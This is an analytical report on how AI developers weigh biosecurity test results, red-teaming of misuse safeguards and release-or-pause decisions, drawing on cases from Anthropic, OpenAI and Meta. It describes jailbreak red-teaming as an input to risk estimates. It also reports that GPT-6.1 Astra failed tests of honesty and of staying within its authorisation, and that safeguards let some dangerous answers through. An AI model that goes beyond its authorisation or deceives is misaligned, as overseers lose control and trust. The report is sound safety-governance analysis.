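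The right way to combine scores also depends on whether an attacker needs all of the tested abilities or only one of them. Suppose that a model gives an attacker a 90% chance of completing one task and, independently, a 10% chance of completing another. The attacker's chance of success is 9% if both tasks are necessary and 91% if either is enough. The average score is 50% in both cases, so averaging loses this difference. An any-alarm rule therefore suits tests of alternative routes to a weapon. When every step is necessary, the developer should pay most attention to the step where the model is weakest, provided that the attacker can't do that step without the model.

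### False alarms and missed dangers

Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a developer runs eight independent tests, each of which wrongly raises an alarm for 5% of safe models. The probability that a safe model passes all eight is 0.95 to the power 8, or about 66%, so at least one test raises a false alarm for the other 34% of safe models.

The obvious remedy is to require several alarms, but this misses more dangerous models. The table assumes that each test catches 40% of them.

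| Alarms needed | Safe models wrongly flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 2% |
| 2 | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 32% |

Whether to flag a model after one alarm or only after two depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Out of 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, requiring two alarms instead of one would wrongly flag about 223 fewer safe models but miss about 18 more dangerous ones. The switch makes sense only if missing a dangerous model is less than about 12 times as bad as wrongly flagging a safe one. If flagged models merely get extra classifiers, missing a model that could help start an epidemic is surely far more than 12 times as bad. The comparison is closer if flagged models are withheld from everyone, including vaccine researchers.

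A developer could instead keep the any-alarm rule and raise the cutoff on every test. Each of the eight tests would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.6% to bring the overall rate down to 5%. Dangerous models would then be more likely to score below the cutoffs, which is also the drawback of requiring more alarms.

All of these figures depend on the tests being independent. Suppose the eight tests are two groups of four, and the tests in each group always agree. The any-alarm rule would then wrongly flag only about 10% of safe models, but it would miss 36% of dangerous ones. A developer that thought the tests were independent would expect to miss 2%.

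### When a second result repeats the first

The same problem affects a developer that estimates a probability. Suppose that before testing, it thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous ability, or odds of 1 to 4. The model then gets a score that a dangerous model is three times as likely to get as a safe one. The developer multiplies the odds by three to get 3 to 4, or a 43% chance.

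Suppose a second test gives an equally strong result. If the tests are independent, the developer multiplies the odds by three again, which gives 9 to 4, or a 69% chance. If the second test only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 43%. A developer that adds safeguards at 50% would therefore add them only if the tests were independent, even though the two scores are the same in both cases.

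Most pairs of tests fall between these extremes. To find out how much a second high score adds, the developer has to compare how likely it is for dangerous and safe models that scored high on the first test. Suppose that, among those models, 90% of the dangerous ones also score high on the second test, compared with 60% of the safe ones. The second high score then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by only 1.5, which raises the probability to 53%.

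Treating overlapping tests as independent can also make a dangerous model look safe. If a model has an estimated 20% chance of being dangerous, and then gets five low scores that are each twice as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, that chance falls to 0.8% if the tests are independent, but only to 11% if they all repeat one another.

Benchmarks that test similar knowledge often nearly repeat each other. For example, SecureBio got almost the same score for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test and on its shortcut-resistant version. The second score is a useful check on the first, but a developer that counted it as fresh evidence of danger would be counting the same virology knowledge twice.

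SecureBio's other knowledge tests overlap less, since the same model improved on some and got worse on others. But they all use written questions, and a model that has learned more from biology papers will tend to do better on all of them. Poor elicitation could lower every score, and none of the tests shows whether a novice could act on the answers.

The overlap between two tests is hard to measure. Newer models tend to score higher on most things, so scores on almost any two benchmarks will rise together over time. Tests whose scores rise together aren't necessarily redundant, because both might be measuring the same real danger. They are redundant to the extent that they give wrong results for the same models, for instance when a harmless model that happens to do well on one also does well on the other. To check this, a developer would need a collection of models already known to be harmless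 or dangerous, and nobody has one. Until someone does, the safest approach is to group similar tests and count each group as roughly one test.

A developer that has several knowledge tests would therefore learn more from a different kind of test than from another knowledge test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some that OpenAI is trying out. Bio-Probe asks a model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have read the answers during training. EUREKA-Bench grades new methods in computational biology for accuracy and novelty, and a third test measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone.

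OpenAI calls these tests exploratory, and their results shouldn't yet count for much. If testers marked each Bio-Probe prediction right or wrong, and a guess had an even chance of being right, a model that only guessed would get at least 15 of 21 right about 4% of the time. Bio-Probe would still add information that a fifth set of virology questions would not.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

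Anthropic made an overall judgement about Claude Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September 2026. It treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for new ones. It bases this mainly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, from three weeks earlier. Across the whole set of tests, Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the evidence about Mythos 5.1.

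Anthropic divides that evidence into exercises with human experts and automated tests, and groups the automated tests by the threshold each is relevant to. The main results for Mythos 5.1 do not all support the same conclusion.

| Evidence on Mythos 5.1 | Cutoff or comparison | Result | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.80 is notable | 0.81 and 0.87 | Towards CB-1 |
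| Virology Capabilities Test | Human experts score 21.6% | 58% | Towards CB-1 |
| Getting designs past checks on DNA orders | Five criteria per target | Met all five for one target in ten | Away from danger, but Anthropic doubts the test |
| Biologists' ratings, from 0 to 4 | 4 means comparable to a world-leading expert | Median of 2 | Away from CB-2 |
| Chemists' ratings on the same scale | As above | Two "knowledgeable expert", one 0 | Away from CB-2, with wide disagreement |
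| Reviewers' criticisms | No number | Guesses presented as exact figures; errors of a factor of ten or more | Away from CB-2 |

Two further automated tests bear on CB-2. One is the RNA design task, and in the other the model predicts how well altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will package their contents. Even a very good score on the RNA task may not settle whether a model meets CB-2, because CB-2 concerns much rarer specialists than most of the people who have attempted the task.

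The DNA-order test is the clearest case of Anthropic putting judgement ahead of a score. The model succeeded on only one target in ten, a low score that a developer wanting to call the model safe could have emphasised. Anthropic discounted the test and treated the model as having reached CB-1. The low score would have made no difference under a rule that requires a model to score below the cutoff on every test, because its scores on the virology tasks were already above their cutoff.

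For CB-2, Anthropic relied on judgement instead of a numerical cutoff. A rating of 4 describes roughly the help that would cross the threshold, but the company's policy doesn't specify how many experts would have to give that rating. If one chemist in three had given Mythos 5.1 a 4, the policy would have allowed Anthropic to treat it as either an alarm or an outlier.

Anthropic argues mainly that the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human expertise. On this view, good judgement is necessary, and high scores elsewhere can't make up for a lack of it. That is reasonable when the question is whether a model can replace a specialist, because an adviser who knows every paper but is often wrong by a factor of ten would be dangerous to rely on.

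But the argument is weaker if the user can correct the mistakes, as skilled users of Mythos 5.1 tended to do. To establish that a weakness is disqualifying, Anthropic would have to show that the well-resourced team described in its CB-2 threshold could not make up for it. The most direct test would be to give such teams a harmless design problem that normally needs a rare specialist, and compare teams that have the model with teams that have the specialist.

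Anthropic used similar reasoning in an earlier case. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* notes that Anthropic considered Opus 5 weaker than Mythos 5 and gave it less restrictive biological classifiers, although Opus 5 looked slightly better on virology. Anthropic explained that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged how much a task required. The virology scores were weak evidence either way, since the two models' ranking reversed when Anthropic updated its test set-up.

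Judging each model by its similarity to the last can also hide a large improvement made up of many modest ones. Anthropic has already become less confident in its CB-2 conclusions. In June 2026, it called the one about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and in September it held the one about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Comparing every new model with one fixed reference, such as Mythos Preview, would make gradual progress easier to see.

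Anthropic partly hedged its judgement by giving Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In Google DeepMind's terms, the release rests on a control case for known weapons and an inability case for new ones. If the inability case is wrong, the safeguards will still stop some people seeking help with a new weapon, though nobody calculated how large that safety margin should be.

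### A safety case that ends in a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use red-teaming results to estimate harm. In its hypothetical example, the model is dangerous without safeguards, so the developer cannot make an inability case. Instead, the developer has to show that the safeguards keep expected harm below a chosen threshold, T.

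The developer starts by measuring how long the safeguards delay people. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers the likely paths to harm. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and graders score each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. The result is a curve for each red-teamer that shows how much help they had obtained after a given number of hours.

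The developer tests account bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, a red-teamer who would have been banned is told so and carries on with a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. For example, if a red-teamer spends 40 hours on a jailbreak that would have lost them five accounts, and replacing each account takes ten hours, the attack would take 90 hours in total.

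An uplift model then converts these hours into risk. Its other inputs are how long attackers are willing to keep trying and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes the safeguards take five months to defeat.

| Time a person will spend | People per 1,000 attempts | Success without the model | Success with an unprotected model | Success with a protected model |
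|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 900 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 6 months | 90 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 years | 10 | 2% | 5% | 4% |

Without the model, 1,000 attempts produce 0.29 successes on average. An unprotected model raises this to 2.3, and the safeguards bring it down to 0.49. The model adds about 2 successes per 1,000 attempts without safeguards and 0.2 with them. If one attempt occurs every ten years and a success kills 100,000 people, the safeguards reduce the model's added harm from about 20 expected deaths a year to about 2. A developer with a T of 10 could release the protected model but not the unprotected one.

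All of the remaining added risk comes from the ten people willing to spend two years. The other 990 give up or lose so much time that the AI model no longer helps them. If there were 30 such patient people, the added harm would roughly triple, even with the same AI model and safeguards. Red-teaming can't show how many there are. Clymer and colleagues would take some of the inputs to the risk calculation from surveys of specialists, who have made some poor forecasts in this field.

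The estimate can also change after release. A published universal jailbreak could cut the effort required from five months to five minutes, and the added harm would jump back towards 20 deaths a year. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working, watches social media and black markets for new attacks, and commits to repairing the safeguards or restricting access before the estimate exceeds T. The example allows one month for this and includes the risk from a month in which the safeguards fail completely. At 20 deaths a year, a month adds about 1.7 expected deaths. That could be too low, because an attacker could save a month's worth of answers and keep using them after the repair.

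Clymer and colleagues set this out as a tree of claims. The top claim is that the model does not push risk above T. The claims below it include that the requests represent what attackers would ask, that the red-teamers are at least as capable as real novices, and that the developer will keep the safeguards in place. The gap in Anthropic's classifiers on its contractor platforms shows why that last claim needs separate evidence.

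Another claim is that the model poses a risk only by helping novices along the chosen path. For a model like Opus 5.5, this claim depends on the judgement that the model has not reached CB-2. If it could replace a rare specialist, an excellent score in tests with novices would be little evidence about the largest danger.

A long tree of claims can also give false confidence. This one has eleven claims at the ends of its branches. If the claims were independent and a developer were 95% sure of each, it would be only 57% sure that all of them were true. One false claim wouldn't necessarily push the risk above T, since several of the estimates are deliberately cautious. But a developer that finds every step convincing should still check how sure it is of the whole argument.

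Developers have started to publish arguments in this form, though not yet mainly about biology. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. It describes some problems as only "somewhat unlikely", so critics can see which parts of the argument are weakest.

### What outsiders need to see

Outsiders can check a combined judgement only if they can assess its parts. McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found that reports often don't give other experts enough information to vouch for the quality of chemical and biological tests. They propose a reporting standard with 28 criteria in six categories and include examples of good reporting. Developers can use the standard as a checklist, and critics can use it to compare reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark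 evaluations* (2025) applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025. These were published before the standard, so the comparison shows what developers did without one.

The AI Evaluator Forum lists AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments, among its work. SecureBio aims to follow the standard and reviewed its own compliance in its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluator may be generous when it assesses itself, but the review gives readers specific points to challenge. Readers need this kind of detail to make use of outside testing. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as external evaluators, but the names are not much use to readers who don't know which dangers each one tested for and what it found.

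Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, including the test questions. In an article that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators clearly state a test's purpose and method but withhold hazardous data and jailbreaks.

A developer could still explain how it combined the results. It could publish which tests it treated as overlapping, which it planned and then dropped, and where it set aside a score, none of which would help anyone grow a virus. A list of dropped tests would be especially useful, because a developer that ran 20 tests and reported only the eight most reassuring could mislead readers even if it described all eight accurately.

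### Can a broad judgement be wrong?

Critics of broad judgement worry that a developer can dismiss a high score by saying that the test was unrealistic or the model lacks judgement, but accept a low score as confirmation that the model is safe. thezvi makes a related complaint about Anthropic's tests of whether models can work autonomously. Models now score too high on these tests for the results to distinguish between them, and he objects that the company is "going on vibes" with no sign of a replacement.

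Defenders of judgement reply that fixed rules fail because of saturation. Suppose every dangerous model beats a cutoff, but so do 95% of safe ones. Beating it would raise a 20% probability of danger to only 21%, and eight independent results like that would raise it to only 27%. A rule that flags a model for beating any one cutoff would flag nearly every new model. The developer would then have to restrict all the flagged models, raise the cutoffs or start ignoring the alarms.

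The defenders are right about saturated tests, but that isn't a reason to give up fixed rules for the tests that still work. A developer can publicly retire a saturated test, explain why and name a replacement. As with a single test cutoff, it can also record beforehand which overall results would change its mind. For CB-2, these might be two out of ten experts giving a rating of 4, or generalist teams using the model doing as well as specialist teams on a design problem. The developer could still depart from its rule, but it would have to explain why this case was different.

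Over several releases, outsiders could then check whether a developer overrides its rule more often towards release than towards caution. If both were equally likely, six overrides in a row towards release would happen less than 2% of the time. Such a run could have an innocent explanation, because a developer that deliberately sets low cutoffs will have more false alarms to override than false reassurances. The developer could support that explanation by showing that later, better tests found the same models safe.

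## Deciding to release, restrict or withhold

Once a developer has combined its test results, a few people use them to decide whether to release, restrict or withhold the model. Most of the others involved, inside and outside the company, can advise them but can't stop a release.

### Who decides inside the companies

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to release, restrict or withhold a model. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what the April 2025 version of the company's policy allows each person to do. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence, judges whether a model has reached High or Critical capability, and recommends safeguards. The chief executive can reject the recommendations or decide without hearing from the group. The chief executive also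 appoints the group's members and is responsible for funding the tests. Only the board can reverse a decision, and one of its committees can demand reports for that purpose.

Coggins and colleagues doubt that the board would be an effective check, because it tried to hold the chief executive to account in 2023 and failed. They also say he co-leads the oversight committee, but their evidence is the 2024 announcement of its original members, so this may be out of date.

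Their main conclusion, that the framework guarantees no safety measures, depends partly on how they define a demand. They count a rule as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and they describe the framework as materially nothing more than a PDF file. No company policy could pass that test. Their narrower point, that a chief executive who overrules the safety advisers is still following the framework, is stronger. A law that requires companies to follow their published frameworks therefore probably wouldn't prevent such a decision.

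The clause on competitors lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival releases a High or Critical model, but OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information that supports this last claim. Outsiders could check that the announcement was made, but OpenAI itself judges the overall risk.

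Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives the main decisions to two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer. They rate the model using tests run without safeguards. Once the safeguards are in place, they can ask for more tests or safeguards, or approve the release. Employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, but the reports go to an internal governance team and the same two executives, so a complaint that the Chief AI Officer had approved a dangerous model would also go to that officer.

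Anthropic's rules on who must approve its risk reports, described earlier, don't act as a gate before each release. The reports cover the risk from its AI systems as a whole. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi considers the lack of a gate the worst omission in the February 2026 rewrite: "There is no pre-deployment gate mechanism here." Google reviews models before release, but that review is internal, as is xAI's final judgement. Each of the five companies makes the final judgement on models it would earn money from.

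### What outsiders can stop

The US government tests some models before release, but only if the developer agrees. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes an executive order of June 2026 that asks companies for access up to 30 days before a launch. The White House finalised its testing framework by early August and kept it confidential. Nobody has to publish the results or disclose whether a company took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive", but the public has learned little else. If reviewers thought a model could help someone start an epidemic, they could tell the developer, but the order gave them no way to stop the release.

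In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict the use of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models abroad, and the company responded by suspending them for everyone. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that officials were concerned about jailbreaks. The Hacker News (2026) covered Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks, so this wasn't clearly a biological case, though officials could presumably use the same power in one. A critic quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it cut off allied governments that needed the models for cyberdefence.

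The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic said it had closed the bypasses, according to *WSJ*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Closing the known bypasses is a condition that is clear and quick to meet, but it is little evidence of how long the next bypass would take to find.

Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture to work inside the company as evaluators with "employee-like access". thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have given evaluators less access than they promised, to protect their intellectual property. Even if an embedded evaluator finds a serious fault, as SecureBio did from outside in GPT-6.2 Astra, the developer still decides whether to delay the release.

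thezvi also notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise that appears only in the second document may therefore not be one that the state can enforce.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is an early example of a decision made under uncertainty. In TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that in internal tests the model had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models. He did not claim to know that it was dangerous, but said it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Under Anthropic's rule, that was enough to justify the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and the company released the model with them. Kaplan added that the model could return to the looser ASL-2 standard if further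 tests showed it didn't need ASL-3.

This rule let Anthropic act without settling what the test results meant. Following it cost the company fairly little, because the stricter safeguards were ready by the launch. Earlier that month, while Anthropic was still finalising them, Kaplan said the company really didn't want to affect customers. Claude was then bringing in more than $2 billion a year. A developer that can't rule out a danger and has no adequate safeguards faces a much more expensive choice, which Anthropic did not have to make in 2025.

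Anthropic also had to rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protection, ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that in 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would give warning of it. The policy in force at the launch described the abilities that would require ASL-4 but did not include those detailed tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the company had changed how the levels worked in October 2024.

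Anthropic was relying on two conclusions, that Opus 4 might help novices and that it didn't need ASL-4. Outsiders who accepted the first had little to dispute, since the company had already added safeguards for that risk. The second, which favoured release, was harder to check because Anthropic hadn't named a test beforehand that outsiders could compare the results with. This criticism doesn't show that the model needed ASL-4.

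### GPT-5 and a rating that went down

OpenAI reportedly moved in the other direction with GPT-5. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2026, says that in summer 2025 the company internally flagged the model as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. OpenAI released it, employees kept finding problematic answers, and in the autumn the company lowered the rating. Business Today gives the original label as "potentially high-risk", which suggests that OpenAI again couldn't rule the ability out.

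A company ought to be able to lower a model's rating. If it adds safeguards whenever it can't exclude a dangerous ability, it will add them to some models that lack the ability, and better tests should reveal which. An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence this might take. Suppose a company thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its model has the ability, and it keeps the strict safeguards unless that chance falls below 10%. It runs a new test that clears nine in ten safe models but also one in five dangerous ones. If the test clears the model, the chance that it has the ability falls to exactly 10%. One fairly good test would therefore not quite be enough, and the company would need a second one that didn't merely repeat the first.

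Neither The Decoder nor Business Today reports what evidence led OpenAI to lower the rating or whether the company removed any safeguards as a result. A rating below High would end the framework's requirement for them, but a company may keep them anyway.

The investigation also covered what users had obtained. Hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relays OpenAI's response that most of the requests concerned poisons. The distinction matters because poisons can't start an epidemic, but a sizeable minority of the requests could still have concerned pathogens. The safeguards blocked most requests, according to Business Today. Some users nevertheless received step-by-step answers that someone with school-level biology could follow, and specialists who later read the conversations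 considered some answers lethally accurate.

Those answers prove that the safeguards sometimes failed. They are weaker evidence that the original rating was right, because the rating depends on uplift. The subheading of Pearl's article says that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models, and reading the conversations afterwards can't settle whether that is true.

OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, which the law did not require. That choice also bears on later ratings, because police or intelligence agencies might have found out which users had a laboratory, materials or a serious plan. A developer trying to estimate how many real attackers use its model has few other ways to learn that.

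### Meta's Muse models

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without publishing the weights, although the company had been publishing models for over a decade. Meta said in its announcement that it had tested the model for chemical and biological threats before and after adding protections, and that the results demonstrated "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured". It did not cite those tests, or anything else, as its reason for keeping the weights closed.

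Meta's rules would nevertheless make it hard to publish the weights of a model that was dangerous in biology. Meta may release a model that could substantially contribute to a catastrophe only if safeguards reduce its risk to "moderate or lower". Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, so the relevant test result for an open release is the one without them. A High rating would therefore nearly always mean keeping the weights closed. Closed weights don't imply a High rating, because a company may keep them closed to make money, and the framework lets Meta consider other factors in its final decision. Meta must update its published safety report if it moves a model from a closed to an open release.

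The case of Muse Wonder, in October, came closer to a decision about biology. Meta could not rule out that the model was high-risk in biology and chemistry without safeguards, and it rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. Under Meta's framework, that rating means the model could not substantially contribute to any of the company's threat scenarios, which is a stronger claim than "moderate or lower" suggests. The scenarios range from small, low-skilled groups seeking a known weapon to a group with extensive resources trying to develop a new biological agent faster.

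One such scenario is enough to make a model high-risk, so Meta effectively uses an any-alarm rule. The safeguards then have to work in every scenario, whether the user is a novice asking directly or an expert disguising the request. The framework sets no numerical threshold for any scenario. Meta usually judges the remaining risk through a threat-modelling exercise, in which specialists work out how an attack might happen and how much the model would contribute.

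### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced several delays, and some of the coverage confused them. Johnson's article describes a six-week delay to the company's latest release, but ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) specifies that the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first stage of training a new model. The pause on releases is separate, and the passage Johnson quotes gives no end date for it.

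| What Anthropic delayed | Reason | When it resumes |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers not yet good enough | When the company has improved them |
| Pretraining of the next model | A higher standard of safety, with no specific incident | January, or later if the company is not satisfied with its progress |
| Full use of one model by its own staff | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | No condition quoted |

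The release pause isn't necessarily about biology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, mentions biological weapons near the start, as one example of what people could do with a poorly safeguarded model, but the quoted passage on the pause refers only to "misuse classifiers". According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the new classifiers Anthropic launched with Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, research biology and distillation (copying a model by training another one on its answers). The weak classifier could have been for any of these areas.

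The passage doesn't give a number either, but its reference to what "more capable models require" explains why a filter that was good enough in the summer might not be in the winter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model doubles an attacker's chance of success and its successor multiplies it by ten. In the earlier formula, the added harm is proportional to the multiplier minus one, so it rises from one unit to nine. If the old model's classifiers let 1% of attackers through, the new model's would have to let through about 0.1% to keep the added harm the same. A standard that rises with the model's ability is therefore reasonable, but an outsider can't tell from Amodei's words how far the classifiers fell short.

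The word "general" may matter too, because a pause on general release still lets a company give a model to vetted customers, who often get looser filters anyway. The pause seems recent, since Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had kept releasing new models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

The pause is also evidence about how a company behaves without a firm commitment. thezvi had worried that after the February rewrite Anthropic might not even consider pausing. It did pause, and Amodei described the delays as costly. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, so the delays did not obviously drive investors away, though one day's trading so soon after a stock market debut is weak evidence about the long run. But Anthropic chose to pause, so it can also choose when to resume, and it has not published anything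 that would let outsiders judge whether it resumed too early.

### Models held back for other reasons

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of how the model behaved, and none of the company's stated reasons concerned biology. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also failed tests of honesty. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* likewise presents the decision as OpenAI's own.

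Preventing a model from going beyond its instructions and preventing biological misuse require different fixes. Better biological classifiers would not stop a model from going beyond its instructions, and a model that follows instructions perfectly could be more useful to an attacker. Counting GPT-6.1 Astra as a model withheld over biological risk would make the biological rules look stricter than they have been.

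In August 2026, Anthropic had no plan to release a model called Model 2, though its staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company may keep a model to itself because it is dangerous, it costs too much to run or a better one is nearly ready. Without a stated reason, an unreleased model is poor evidence that any safety rule worked.

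### What has decided the cases

The table adds ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released with stronger safeguards as a precaution, and leaves out Model 2, for which there is no stated reason.

| Case | Danger | What decided it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Biology | Anthropic couldn't rule out the ability | Released with stricter safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Biology | OpenAI had no definitive evidence either way | Released with stricter safeguards |
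| GPT-5, 2025 | Biology | An internal rating, reportedly lowered later | Released |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Several | Meta judged that it met the framework | Released with closed weights |
| Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | Jailbreaks | A US export restriction | Suspended, then restored |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model's behaviour | Failed safety and alignment tests | Withheld |
| Muse Wonder, October 2026 | Biology and chemistry | Meta couldn't rule out high risk without safeguards | Remaining risk rated moderate or lower |
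| Anthropic's new models, November 2026 | Misuse, subject not named | Classifiers below the company's standard | General release paused |

In three of the eight cases, the developer acted because it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability. In none of them has a company publicly named a particular score as the reason. Numbers still had some influence. Trials with novices contributed to the decision on Claude Opus 4, for example, and the "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra missed may well have been a score. But nobody could have predicted these decisions from the published cutoffs alone.

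In all three "cannot rule out" cases, the developer adopted stricter safeguards and did not withhold the model. The releases that were stopped had a safeguard that was too weak or a model that misbehaved. This follows from the companies' policies, which allow the release of a model with a dangerous ability if its safeguards are good enough. Even a very high score on a virology test will not stop a release as long as the developer believes its safeguards are sufficient. For a developer that already assumes its model is dangerous, measurements of the safeguards are the most likely to change the decision.

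Eight cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and they are not a random sample. Companies announce launches, but they don't have to disclose that they delayed a model, for example by three months, after a bad result on a biological test. There may have been several such delays, and counting them would make the companies look more cautious than the table does.

### What a condition for resuming would contain

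A company that pauses a release needs a criterion for ending the pause. A date is not enough, because the company may not have fixed the problem by then. "Until we improve our classifiers" is too vague, because catching one more harmful request in a million would count as an improvement.

A usable condition for ending a pause starts from the fault that caused it. Suppose red-teamers found that a company's classifiers missed 4% of disguised requests about the steps attackers find hardest, and the company calculates from its risk limit that it can accept 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the company would need to test 299 distinct new requests with no misses, or 628 with at most two. A good classifier is more likely to pass the larger test. If a good classifier fails, the company will wait unnecessarily or start looking for excuses to ignore the result.

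Retesting raises the chance that a system passes by luck. A company under pressure to launch will adjust its classifiers and test them again after each failure. A system whose true miss rate is exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each time by luck. After ten attempts without any real improvement, the chance that it has passed at least once is 40%. The company could allow for this by deciding in advance how many attempts it will make and making each test stricter. With ten attempts, requiring 528 requests without a miss at each attempt would keep the total chance of a lucky pass just under 5%. Each attempt also has to use new requests.

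The condition should include testing by people, because a fixed set of requests doesn't adapt to the model's answers. The company could pay ten experts to spend 100 hours each looking for a universal jailbreak. If none of them found one, and if a discovery was equally likely in any hour, the company could be 95% confident that finding one takes more than about 330 expert hours on average. Assuming equal likelihood favors the company, because attackers learn and may be more likely to succeed in their hundredth hour than in their first.

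The condition must also limit how often biologists' questions trigger false alarms. It must specify the model version and every way people can access it, including routes such as the contractor platforms that Anthropic's classifiers did not cover for eleven months.

Someone has to decide whether the company has met the condition, and an embedded evaluator would be a better choice than the executive waiting to launch the model. Companies may be unwilling to give an outsider a veto, but they could let the evaluator publish a short statement on whether the condition was met. They could also agree to explain their decision if they launched without meeting it. This would partly answer thezvi's objection that tests and audits have no consequences, though a company willing to accept the embarrassment could still launch.

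thezvi also doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. The same worry applies here, since a company that knows the test can prepare for it. Publishing the limits and the sample sizes while keeping the requests secret would make that harder. It would also give an attacker very little, because knowing that a filter misses fewer than 1% of requests doesn't reveal which ones.

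A company could resume release in stages, giving the model to vetted biologists after the first successful test and to the public after the second, and watching for bypasses in between. It should decide beforehand what would make it suspend access again, such as a universal jailbreak that remains unfixed for more than three days. Anthropic was able to suspend Fable and Mythos for everyone in June 2026, but nobody can recall published weights. Before an open release, the company would therefore have to meet every condition with the model's safeguards removed.

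Finally, the company has to decide in advance what it will do if a rival releases a similar model during the pause, because otherwise it will have to decide while it is losing customers. OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its safeguards are a reasonable starting point, particularly the requirements to announce the change and to stay more protective than the rival.
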